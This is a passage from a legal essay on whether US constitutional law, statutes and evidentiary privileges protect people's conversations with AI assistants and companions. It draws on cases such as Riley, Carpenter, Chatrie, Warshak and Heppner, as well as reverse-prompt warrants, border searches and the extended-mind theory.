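*Riley* requires a warrant but did not settle how much of a phone one warrant may cover. In *People v. Hughes* (2020), the Michigan Supreme Court held that officers who had a warrant to search a man's phone for evidence of drug dealing needed a new one to search it for evidence of an armed robbery. The court went further in *People v. Carson* (2025), ruling that the warrant itself must limit the search. Pinsof and Lynch (2025), in *Fourth Amendment Victory*, welcomed the decision because family photographs and messages to a doctor often have no connection with the crime. A New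 Jersey appeals court reached a similar result that September. According to Bloomberg Tax's *NJ Judges Reject Police Subpoena for Expansive Phone Search* (2025), police there need particular reasons to search an entire phone beyond the days of the alleged offence, and the fact that suspects often hide files is not enough.

Other courts allow broader searches. Lexipol's *Searching Cellphones* describes a First Circuit case in which officers with a warrant for evidence of drug trafficking found videos of a different crime. The court upheld the search because modern drug investigations often turn up evidence in photographs and videos as well as in messages.

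The narrower approach is better for users of AI assistants, but it is hard to apply to a chat history. A warrant can exclude photographs or limit the search of messages to one week in March. But a single conversation with an assistant may move from a tax question to a miscarriage and back, and an officer can't find the part about tax without seeing the rest. In *Making Warrants Great Again*, Granick (2026) looks for ways to stop warrants for electronic data from turning into general searches. The good-faith exception makes that harder because a defendant can show that a warrant was invalid and still lose the case, as in *Tew*.

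### Consent, passcodes and fingerprints

Owners can also consent to a phone search, as police say the vandalism suspect with the ChatGPT history did. That permission has limits, as it did in *Jardines*. Someone who tells an officer to "have a look" at a phone probably expects him to read messages, not to question an assistant that can open a bank account. Courts have not settled this, and an owner who wants to limit the search would be wise to say so when consenting.

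The Fifth Amendment may help an owner who refuses to unlock the phone. It says nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself, and it covers "testimonial" acts, those that communicate what a person knows or thinks. It usually doesn't cover taking someone's blood or fingerprints, but courts disagree about whether it covers using a fingerprint to unlock a phone.

In *United States v. Payne* (2024), an officer used a man's thumb to open his phone. The Ninth Circuit allowed it because the act "required no cognitive exertion" (quoted in 9to5Mac), like a blood draw. In January 2025, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown*, where agents had made a suspect unlock his phone. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025) explains that the judges considered this more than a physical act because he had revealed how to unlock the phone. Law360's *DC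 Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol* adds that they compared the unlocking to a lie-detector test, which also uses the body to find out what a person knows. The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Payne*, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) finds it unclear how the two decisions fit together. Much may depend on whether the police press a finger to the phone or order its owner to open it.

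Passcodes have stronger protection because a person must recall them, but state courts are divided. The highest courts of Indiana and Pennsylvania have refused to make suspects give up or enter a passcode, while those of New Jersey and Massachusetts have allowed it when police could already show the suspect knew the code. Ormsbee (2025), in *Opening Pandora's Phone*, writes that investigators with a locked phone face a technological and legal quandary.

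The Fifth Amendment's protection is valuable to an AI companion's user, but it covers the act of opening the phone, not the chats inside, because nobody forced the user to write them. If the police get into the phone another way, the amendment gives the user little help.

### At the border

The protection is weakest at the border, where the government has long searched travellers and their luggage without a warrant. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive in force since January, lets officers do a "basic" search, looking through a phone by hand, without any suspicion. An "advanced" search, in which an officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern.

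Appeals courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires more. George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer in Texas, says that border agents have searched his phone at least five times and once copied everything on it, including confidential messages with clients. In August 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Anibowei (2026) counts six federal appeals courts that never require a warrant for these searches and two that sometimes do. The Ninth Circuit lets agents search without a warrant only for digital contraband. The Fourth Circuit requires a warrant for a forensic search unless the agents suspect an offence connected with the purposes of border control. Anibowei has an interest in making the conflict look serious, but the government called it "entrenched" in an earlier case.

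Appeals courts are moving in the government's favour on phone searches done by hand at the border. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 2026 that these searches require no suspicion. The Seventh Circuit reaffirmed the same rule in July, in an alleged cyber fraud case described in National Law Review's *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant* (2026). But in 2023 Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, held that *Riley*'s reasoning generally requires a warrant at the border too.

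The distinction between basic and advanced searches rests on the assumption that a person searching a phone by hand can read only a limited amount. An assistant removes that limit, because a border officer could ask it to summarise two years of messages and have the answer within moments. A U.S. Customs and Border Protection directive forbids officers to use a phone to reach data held only on remote servers, and requires the phone to be offline during the search. Being offline would disable an assistant that runs in the cloud, but not one that runs on the phone. Because the officer would have connected no equipment, the summary would count as a basic search under a literal reading of the directive. The officer would still have one reason to hesitate, since the directive also warns against changing the contents of the device, and a new question would normally appear in the chat history.

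So a user who runs a companion on their own device to keep the company from seeing their conversations may be more exposed in an airport search than one whose conversations are stored only on a server.

### Is the phone part of its owner's mind?

In *Riley*, Roberts joked that a visitor from Mars might take the mobile phone for a part of the human body. Some philosophers make a similar claim seriously. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a process outside the head should count as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. They imagined two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because he used the notebook as Inga used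 her memory.

Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He had also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary. They did not think every reference book was part of its reader's mind.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool does not become part of a mind by being closely connected to one. They say that thoughts, unlike the marks in a notebook, have meaning without people having to agree on it. Robert Rupert argues that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack, so it is simpler to say that the mind uses tools. Clark and Chalmers can answer that information counts as part of a mind because of its role in guiding action, regardless of how it is stored. Kim Sterelny objects that other people can tamper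 with a tool in a shared space much more easily than with a memory, so a sensible person keeps checking it. This objection is harder to answer when the tool is an assistant.

An AI assistant only partly meets the conditions. It is always available, and a list of medicines that the user dictated to it looks much like an entry in Otto's notebook. But it also holds inferences the user has never seen, its answers can be wrong, and the company that runs it can change how it works overnight, so nobody should trust it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook.

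The theory would still protect some things that the comparison with a home would not. Police with a warrant can search a house, but no warrant can make a suspect tell them what he remembers. If a chat history were part of the user's mind, reading it would look more like forced testimony than a search, and even a judge's approval might not be enough. Courts already require a stronger justification for some intrusions on the body. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to let Virginia operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet, although the bullet would probably have been evidence. The protection would also apply wherever the user went, so border officers could not search a phone as freely as a suitcase. It would cover damage to the chat history as well as reading it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as wrong as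 interfering with the person. On that view, a company that erased an assistant's memory would be closer to injuring the user than to breaching a contract.

This goes too far as a rule for the police. Courts have long let officers seize diaries with a warrant, but this rule would put Otto's notebook off limits even if it contained his plan for a robbery. Officers would also have to work out which files the phone's owner relied on in the right way before they opened any. The case for protection against tampering is stronger, since it does not keep evidence from the courts.

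The theory fits people with AI companions least well, because someone who confides in a companion usually values it as somebody else, with its own opinions. Clark and Chalmers did allow that one person's mind might extend into another's, as in a couple who depend on each other's memories. But the police can still ask a husband what his wife told him, even if she relies on him to remember it, and any right he has to refuse comes from the law of privilege, not from a theory of the mind.

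## Are conversations protected when a company stores them?

Police can read what a suspect told an AI assistant without his phone, because the company usually has a copy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the constitutional protection of that copy may depend largely on the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in 1970s cases about bank records and telephone numbers, and narrowed it in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. That case concerned phone location records and the justices did not discuss AI, but their reasoning gives chatbot users a stronger claim to protection than they had before.

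### Bank slips, dialled numbers and email

In the early 1970s, federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still in Georgia. In response to subpoenas, two banks handed over his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment claim because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that they would pass it on.

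In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim in Baltimore started getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police asked the telephone company to record the numbers that Michael Smith dialled from home, and one was the victim's. The Court reasoned that callers know the company needs the number to connect the call, so Smith could not expect it to stay private.

A chat log looks a lot like Miller's bank records. The user sends the words to a company, wants its computers to process them, and has accepted terms that allow other uses. But in *Smith* the Court stressed that the device recorded only dialled numbers, not speech. The words of a telephone call had been protected since *Katz*. By that distinction, a chatbot user's messages resemble the words of a call, and the times of use resemble the dialled numbers.

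The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended the protection of content to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators suspected Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements, of fraud, and they got about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court compared email to letters and telephone calls. A postal worker could open a letter and an operator could listen to a call, but the police still needed a warrant to do either. The court held that the government needed a warrant for the emails too. The emails could still be used at Warshak's trial because the agents had relied in good faith on a federal statute.

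*Warshak* is the closest precedent for a chat log, but the judges said that a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their email. A prosecutor would quote the terms that let AI companies' staff read conversations. The user could answer that the provider in *Warshak* had also reserved some access to its customers' information, and that the judges did not think limited access was enough to defeat that expectation. It remains unclear how much reading by staff would be enough.

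Warshak's comparison of email providers to the post office is an imperfect fit for AI companies. An email provider carries a message to someone else, but an AI user is writing to the company's own system. The company therefore looks more like the recipient of a letter, who may give it to the police.

### From phone masts to Google's location records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops ordered two mobile carriers to hand over records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his position about 101 times a day. The government relied on *Miller* and *Smith*, but the Supreme Court refused, by five to four, to extend them. The Court reasoned that location records reveal far more than deposit slips, and that nobody really "shares" them, because phones create them automatically and are hard to live without.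 It called the decision narrow and left open whether police could get less than a week of data without a warrant.

Okello Chatrie's case tested those limits. In May 2019 a gunman took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and cameras revealed little except that he seemed to be talking on a mobile phone as he approached. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. Google could comply because its Location History service recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

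Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of them and got two hours of location data for each, including movements beyond the 150 metres. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Chatrie.

The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan found Location History more precise and more personal than the records in *Carpenter*. Google's users could edit their history and consulted it to remember a restaurant or a holiday, whereas customers never look at a carrier's cell-tower records. She called the history "a personal journal of a user's movements" and likened it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars,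 which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered with an example from *Kyllo*, in which an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She said the same is true of an officer who takes a small piece of a phone's history. She also noted that the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A two-hour limit helps police more than it protects anyone else when they can choose any two hours from a complete record.

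The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan replied that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not tell them how often Google would record their location or that the police might get the data. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some choice. They do not share private information with a company, in the legally relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

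### How well the reasoning fits a chat log

A chat log most resembles a journal. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) regard it as the purest example of the kind of record Kagan described, because it is a running account of a person's thinking in their own words. The user can scroll back through it, rename a conversation or delete it. The government had argued that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit, but a chat about the appointment probably would.

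The comparison weakens for data the user never sees, such as a score from a safety filter or a guess about the user's mood. It is also harder to apply to deleted chats. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The court later scaled the order back, but the data already saved could still be produced. It would be odd for users to lose protection for chats they had tried to destroy, even though a prosecutor might argue that they never really controlled those records.

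Kagan's point about looking backwards also applies to stored conversations. Before phones, the police could rarely reconstruct where an ordinary person had been months earlier, or what he had said to a friend unless the friend remembered. But police have always been able to find old diaries and letters, so the point supports requiring a warrant for a chat log, as for a diary in a drawer, and not barring police from reading it altogether.

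Kagan's reasoning fits chatbot conversations least well on the question of sharing. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his location "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". A phone sends its location without any effort from its owner, but a chatbot user writes a message and wants an answer to it. Miller likewise wanted his bank to use his cheques. The best reply is that the user wants software to process the message and does not want anyone at the company to read it. Kagan's list of protected material included emails and documents, which people also write deliberately and Google's computers also process.

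Damien Diggs, a former US attorney whose comments appear in a note from the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), expects that the police could also argue that users have no privacy in their chats because companies train on them. *Chatrie* makes this argument harder to accept, because the defendant kept his protection even though Google used Location History to improve its apps and, as the dissent pointed out, to target advertisements.

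Is talking to an AI companion one of "the ordinary things cell-phone users do"? Few American adults use chatbots for companionship, but Kagan rejected a test based on popularity because she thought nobody could apply it. She asked what would happen if a feature were universal within one age group, or if a popular feature fell out of fashion. The phrase also refers to phones, though many people use the same chatbot on a laptop, and it would make little sense to protect a question typed on a phone but not a follow-up typed on a laptop.

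Whether a company warns its users could matter more than how popular its service is. The Court gave weight to what Google had left out of its prompt. If judges decide cases by whether users were warned, Gemini's on-screen warning about human reviewers could leave its users with less protection from the police than users of services that disclose less. That would give other companies a reason not to warn their users.

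### Gorsuch's property theory and Alito's dissent

Justice Gorsuch would discard the reasonable-expectations test. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and he understood "effects" to cover almost any personal property. Google promised to guard the location data against unauthorised access, and its agreement called the data the user's information and let him review, edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch reasoned that these are an owner's powers, and several states' computer crime laws treat data as property. On this theory, a user still owns data that Google stores, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet. The government therefore began its search when it made Google look through the data, before any officer saw the results.

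This theory suits chat logs well, because it does not depend on whether the user meant to share the words. OpenAI's terms have long given users ownership of what they type and of the answers. A user would have a weaker claim to inferences that the company makes. Protection would also depend on a contract, so a provider could shrink its customers' constitutional rights by changing its terms. Gorsuch relied heavily on the contract, though not on it alone.

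In dissent, Justice Alito imagined a traveller who lets an agency keep a record of his trips in return for advice on where to go. He argued that, until at least the late nineteenth century, the traveller could not have objected if a grand jury demanded the agency's records. Alito also distinguished a file from the facts in it. Google had given the police a spreadsheet of times and places, and he argued that Chatrie did not own the fact that he had been near the credit union. Similarly, if Chatrie had written a memoir of the robbery, the police could have asked his proofreader what it said.

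The proofreader comparison is troubling for anyone who edits a diary with an AI assistant. Under Alito's reasoning, police could perhaps ask the company whether a user had mentioned a knife, as long as they did not take the conversation. But a proofreader who has read the memoir can answer from memory, while the company would have to search the user's file, which is what Gorsuch thought Google had done.

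Alito thought that purchase histories, Google searches and Venmo payments still fell "squarely within the third-party doctrine". He also predicted that the majority's limits would not last and that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance". He meant this as a criticism, but lawyers for chatbot users will probably cite it to support their arguments.

The majority ruled only on location information, so its remarks about emails and documents do not bind lower courts. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third steps unlawful, because the officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The officers had first asked for fuller data on all 19 people and cut the list only when Google insisted. Chatrie may still lose, since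 the trial judge had already admitted the evidence, finding that the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

### What the Stored Communications Act adds

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, restricts what companies that carry or store electronic communications may disclose to others. It protects the contents of a message more strictly than a customer's name or billing details. As written, the Act lets the government obtain some contents without a warrant, including emails more than 180 days old. *Warshak* held that provision unconstitutional, and big technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for content.

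Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a law written for email also covers a conversation with a machine, though this is not obvious. For more than twenty years, courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms as the contents of a communication. A prompt should therefore count as contents too, and so should the reply, because it conveys the substance of the exchange.

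The Act's wording leaves one gap, which might exclude chatbot providers that use conversations for training or advertising. The clause on "remote computing services", roughly companies that store or process data for customers, applies only if the company may not look at the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. A provider excluded by this clause could still qualify under the Act's other category, which covers services that let people send and receive communications. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies fit at least one of the two.

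The government seems to agree, judging by a 2025 warrant to OpenAI that cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template. OpenAI's policy is to release content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes Grok, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders. If the government obtains a user's chats in breach of the Act, the user cannot get them excluded from a criminal trial on that ground alone and must rely on the Fourth Amendment.

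### What investigators have asked for

The first well-known fight over an assistant's recordings ended without a ruling. In November 2015 James Bates, of Bentonville, Arkansas, reported finding a friend, Victor Collins, dead in his hot tub. Police charged Bates with murder, and prosecutors relied partly on his smart water meter, which showed heavy use in the early hours. Police also seized his Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, and served Amazon with a warrant for its recordings. Amazon argued that the First Amendment protected both what people ask its assistant Alexa and what Alexa answers, so the court should require an unusually strong reason for demanding the recordings. Bates then agreed to their release, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

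Chatbot logs attract investigators because users write out their questions and worries at length. The Echo, by contrast, normally sends a recording only after it hears its wake word, so a detective would be lucky to find one that captured the sound of a struggle.

The 2025 warrant to OpenAI came from an investigation of dark-web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material. A man who ran the sites told an undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent that he used ChatGPT, and he pasted some of his exchanges into their chat. According to Gizmodo, one began with the question "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" and another produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. The government asked OpenAI for the account behind the exchanges, along with its other conversations and payment details, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

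The prompt probably did not solve the case, because Gizmodo reports that agents believed they had already identified the man from clues he let slip in conversation. But it showed that OpenAI could find an account from the words alone. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought this warrant was properly limited because it sought one user and the exchanges were distinctive enough to make a mistake unlikely. She also noted that OpenAI had been getting few demands. The company counted 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about double the number in the first half.

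More recent demands have named the user from the start. The FBI used a warrant, still sealed, to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors charged Richard Kim, the former head of Zero Edge, with defrauding the company's investors, and sought his ChatGPT records. Lee (2026) reports in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Kim's lawyers objected on 15 June that the demand was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his discussions with them. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to hand over anything until she had ruled. She then refused to block the warrant, but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

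In all of these cases, the government got a warrant, so no court had to decide whether investigators could have obtained the recordings or chats without one. That practice is somewhat reassuring, but a later administration or a local police force could try to obtain such records without a warrant.

### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect, a reverse-prompt warrant requires an AI company to identify whoever entered certain words. The Sherlock Holmes warrant was a mild example, because investigators already had reason to suspect the person who had typed the question. A broader one might require the company to identify everyone who had asked how long a certain poison takes to work. The list could include a murderer, but also crime writers, nursing students and worried parents.

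Courts have already faced this problem with search engines, and they disagree. In August 2020, an arson at a Denver house killed five members of a family. Police had no suspect, so they used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address in the preceding fifteen days. The results led them to Gavin Seymour. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protected the privacy of his search history. It also found that copying the history had interfered with his possession of it, a point Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*. Because searches involve free expression, the court said judges should examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude". It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

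Pennsylvania's highest court, by contrast, held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Police investigating a rape had asked Google who had looked up the victim's name or address, and found that someone had searched for the address shortly before the attack. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites the ruling as a sign that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively.

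*Kurtz* predates *Chatrie*, and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with Kagan's remarks about ordinary phone use. Pennsylvania courts could distinguish the two cases because Kagan ruled only on location, while a search query is something the user deliberately sends. The same distinction would apply to a prompt. A user can argue that a prompt deserves more protection than a search because it is longer and shows more of the person's reasoning. But that length can also weaken the user's objection to a reverse warrant, because a long, peculiar prompt points to one person, and a warrant for it sweeps in fewer innocent people than a warrant for searches of a street address.

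A search may be too broad even with a warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski compare reverse demands to the geofence warrants that the Fifth Circuit struck down in 2024 as general warrants. Such warrants give the same kind of open-ended authority that Halifax's messengers had when they searched Entick's house. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whose work Pfefferkorn discusses, doubts that the Stored Communications Act authorises reverse searches at all.

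Companies often resist demands for user data before any judge does. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes how Google opposed a 2023 warrant to identify hundreds of people. They had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there on the eve of the 2021 Capitol riot. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the case, but it called this one "grossly overbroad" and said it would expose innocent people to scrutiny over political searches. The dispute was secret, so users could not have objected themselves.

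OpenAI says that a demand must unambiguously identify the account concerned, which seems to rule out a request for a list of unidentified users, but the company can change this policy. Geofence warrants show how quickly a technique can spread once a company starts to comply. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. An AI company could also go beyond matching words by using a model to find conversations that merely resemble a plan, and a warrant for such a search would require the company to find grounds for suspicion as well as evidence.

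### Should surveys decide what is reasonable?

If the Fourth Amendment protects expectations that society accepts, it seems natural to ask people what they expect, as researchers have done for decades. In 1993 Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher had people rate the intrusiveness of fifty kinds of police search, and people rated a search of their bank records as more intrusive than a pat-down. That result is hard to reconcile with *Miller*, which held that bank customers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in those records. In 2015 Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz reported that how long police tracked someone made little difference to most people's expectations. Kagan reached a similar conclusion about duration without a survey.

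Surveys are most useful for testing what judges assume. The third-party doctrine rests partly on the claim that customers knowingly accept a risk, and surveys can show whether they do. But the wording matters a great deal, and the Elon survey did not ask about the police. A fair survey would have to ask separately about staff, advertisers, police with a warrant and police without one.

In *Smith* itself, the Court recognized a deeper problem with relying on people's expectations of privacy. If the government announced on television that it would enter any home without a warrant, people would stop expecting privacy at home, but nobody would think they had lost the right to it. Constant news about leaked chats could lower chatbot users' expectations in the same way. Gorsuch complained in *Chatrie* that judges have never settled whether they are measuring what people expect or deciding what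 people ought to expect, and that they are badly placed to do either. Courts should count survey evidence against a claim that users knowingly gave up their privacy, but should not let the government use it to take away a protection because people have grown used to losing it.

### Statutes that follow the device or the data

Legislatures can avoid the problem by requiring a warrant. Illinois's Protecting Household Privacy Act, which took effect in 2022, generally requires state and local police to get a warrant for what people have said or entered into a household electronic device, even if a company holds the data. Police may also obtain the data without a warrant if the owner consents or in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

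The Act gives home-like protection to devices "primarily intended for use within a household" and excludes personal computers, smartphones and tablets. It therefore protects a woman who asks her kitchen speaker about a miscarriage, but not if she types the same question to the same assistant on her phone, the device on which most people talk to AI. A pendant that listens all day would probably fall outside the Act too, because its owner is meant to wear it out of the house.

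California and Utah chose a better model for this purpose. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, generally requires state and local police to get a warrant before obtaining electronic communications from a device or from the company that stores them. A 2019 Utah law requires a warrant for much of the data people entrust to service providers. Neither law's protection depends on whether the user was at home. Their main limit is that they do not bind federal agents, who sought the chats in the OpenAI cases.

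### How much does a warrant protect?

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, doubts that better rules for government searches are enough while companies hold so much information about everyone. In *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2025), he argues that the law must also restrict what companies collect and keep. A warrant requires only probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the legislature decides what is a crime. Where a state punishes abortion, a woman's questions to a chatbot may be evidence that a judge can lawfully let the police read. Pfefferkorn raises the same worry about warrants aimed at protesters and immigrants, and asks whether OpenAI would fight them.

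The judge who issues a warrant normally hears only from the police. The user may find out only after the search, if at all. Warshak and Seymour each won an important point of law, but the courts still admitted the evidence against them under the good-faith rule.

The warrant rule also does not bind people who are not looking for evidence of a crime. Victims of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. In December a California judge ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be made public in those lawsuits, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The public has a clear interest in those conversations, but the Fourth Amendment would not have prevented a similar order about someone who had hurt no one.

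Google's response to geofence warrants supports Solove's case for limiting what companies keep. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. A year later, the Court ruled for Chatrie, establishing that police need a good reason to search the database Google had already stopped keeping. Google says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History data.

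## Can the conversations be kept out of court?

The legal protections of a home don't keep its contents out of evidence. Police with a valid warrant may read a diary in a bedside drawer, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it if it is relevant. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by the law professors Roth and Wexler, gives the example of a man who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank. That night he writes in his diary that he robbed it and that he told his lawyer. Nobody can make the lawyer repeat the conversation, but if police find the diary while searching his house under a warrant, prosecutors may use the confession in it.

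A client's conversation with a lawyer is protected by a privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings. The privilege protects a relationship rather than a place, so it applies wherever the client and lawyer talk. American law has no such privilege for conversations with an AI. A user who wants more protection than a warrant requirement provides would need one.

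A privilege covers what people said to each other, not the underlying facts, so a client cannot hide a bank robbery by describing it to a lawyer. It also does not stop the police from seizing papers under a warrant. A separate team or a court-appointed official usually sorts out the privileged items afterwards, which is why the judge could leave Richard Kim's privilege claims for later.

### How a relationship earns a privilege

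In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while responding to a report of a fight. Allen's family sued her and learned that she had attended about fifty counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker since the shooting. The trial judge ordered Redmond and the social worker to hand over notes from the sessions. When they refused, he told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

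In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged. The federal rules of evidence let judges develop new privileges "in the light of reason and experience", and the Court asked whether this one served interests important enough to outweigh the need for evidence. It reasoned that patients will not speak frankly to a therapist if their words may be disclosed in a lawsuit. Much of the evidence would therefore never exist without a privilege, so courts would lose little by recognizing one. The majority also refused to let judges weigh the value of the evidence case by case, since patients need to know in advance whether their words will be protected.

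Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that people have mostly taken their troubles to parents, siblings, best friends and bartenders, none of whom has a privilege, however much people depend on them. That makes it harder to argue for a privilege for AI companions, which often resemble a best friend more than a therapist.

*I Call Alexa to the Stand* (Burkett, 2018) sets out an older test for keeping conversations out of court, by John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence. People must speak in confidence, and their relationship must depend on that confidence. The community must also think the relationship worth fostering, and disclosure must harm the relationship more than the evidence would help the court.

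AI companions have trouble meeting the second condition because people confide in them without a privilege and, as the Elon University survey suggests, often without much trust that the conversations are private. The main argument in *Jaffee* is much weaker if people create the evidence even without a privilege. Burkett expected users to hold back once they understood how easily the government could get recordings, and that may still happen as more chats turn up in trials. The third condition is no easier to meet, because society broadly agrees that therapy is worth encouraging but has not agreed that AI companions are.

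Burkett takes a theory more favorable to users from the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, who argues that a privilege protects people's ability to make important choices about their lives with the help of an adviser devoted to their interests. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether they would have talked without the privilege. Burkett thought Amazon's Alexa qualified as such an adviser because it has no interests of its own, but Amazon, which runs Alexa, does have interests.

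### A spouse, a therapist and a lawyer in one

In the United States, a spouse can usually refuse to testify against the other in a criminal case, and confidential conversations between spouses are generally privileged. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, traces the protection back more than five hundred years and quotes a court as saying that it preserves family peace by preventing husband and wife from becoming adversaries. Handing over a chat log doesn't set family members against each other in that way, although the user may well feel betrayed.

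Medical privilege is narrower than many patients assume. Federal courts recognise the psychotherapy privilege from *Jaffee* but no general privilege for doctors, though most states have created one by statute. Lawyer-client privilege covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, so it does not cover casual talk with a friend who is a lawyer.

In one evening, a woman might complain to her AI companion about her husband, ask whether she can safely double her antidepressant, and ask how judges decide custody. If she were talking to people, three sets of rules would apply. Ira Robbins, a law professor who opposes an AI privilege, warns that sorting such conversations by purpose afterwards could be unworkable at the scale of the internet. Lawyers already do similar sorting when a client's emails mix business with legal advice, though they have far fewer messages to sort.

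Cheong imagines a novelist, Brad, who has lived for decades with a superintelligent companion called Amer. Amer proofreads his manuscripts, comforts him and helps raise his adopted son. When the boy's grandparents sue for custody, their lawyers demand 28 years of Amer's records. Cheong argues against letting people marry such systems, but suggests that the law could protect a companion's records because they are sensitive, whatever the relationship is. Judges would then not have to decide whether Amer is more like a wife or a therapist. But the protection would probably be less certain than a privilege, because judges would have to decide how sensitive each record was and how badly the other side needed it.

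### Two rulings on the same day

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions on whether people could withhold their legal work with a chatbot from their opponents.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive in Texas, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents with a warrant then searched his home and seized papers and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. The prosecutors agreed not to read these documents until a judge had decided whether they were privileged.

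In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege for three reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. And Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which tells users it cannot give any. Rakoff considered the third reason a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said he had meant to discuss the results with them. He added that if they had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by later sending them to his lawyers.

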